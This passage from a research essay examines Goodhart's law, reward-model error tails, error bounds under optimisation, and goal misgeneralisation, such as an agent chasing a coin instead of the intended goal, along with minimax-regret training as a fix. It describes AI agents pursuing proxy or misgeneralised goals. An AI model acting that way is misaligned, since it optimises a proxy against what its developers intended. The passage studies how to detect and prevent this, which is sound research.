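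*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. With normal distributions and a goal that varies more than the error, stronger selection raises the goal without limit, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy falls to zero. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The thickness of the tail alone therefore does not determine the outcome.

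Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many directions unconstrained and the error can grow in any of them. But the number of directions does not determine how common extreme errors are, since a sum of many independent light-tailed errors still has a light tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

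The failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption adds little here, because a non-zero error may be harmless. If the proxy is within δ of the true goal for every candidate, the candidate with the highest proxy score is within 2δ of the best possible score on the true goal, however strong the optimisation. The largest error that optimisation can reach is what matters, and the decomposition measures only average errors.

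The proposed limit is also hard to reconcile with the first half of the argument. Stopping early and restricting the model leave it further from the lowest training error or from the Bayes predictor, which steps 3 and 4 treat as failures to satisfy the objective. These measures can be sensible if the objective is a bad proxy, but then departing from it is not the harm. It is also hard to know where to set the limit if nobody can locate the point where optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues have a better case for precaution, since irreversible harm may justify stopping well short of an unknown danger. That case depends on step 7, which some researchers dispute, and the decomposition provides no evidence for or against it.

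### What error measurements can rule out

Error measurements still constrain what a model can have learned. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a high training reward must be pursuing something that correlates with the intended objective in training. If a goal would cause visible mistakes on 5% of inputs from P, a model with a 1% error rate on P cannot have that goal unless it does not act on it there. The bound by Tang and colleagues is also reassuring when a policy stays close to the training data. If the robot moved the spoon behind the head only 1% of the time, C would be about 1.04 and the average reward error could be at most 0.033.

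How much a low error rules out depends on which inputs the team tests. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Using the same mixture in held-out tests makes them more informative. Among 10,000 such levels, about 200 would have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that ignored coins would miss the coin in many of those. Its overall error would still be at most about 2%, so the team would need to check those 200 levels separately to notice the problem.

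Training can give rare cases more weight in a similar way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising the average reward with minimising the largest expected regret in any environment. An agent that ignores the coin loses little reward on average if the coin is rarely out of place, but its regret is large on the levels where the coin has moved. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied environments, but they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.
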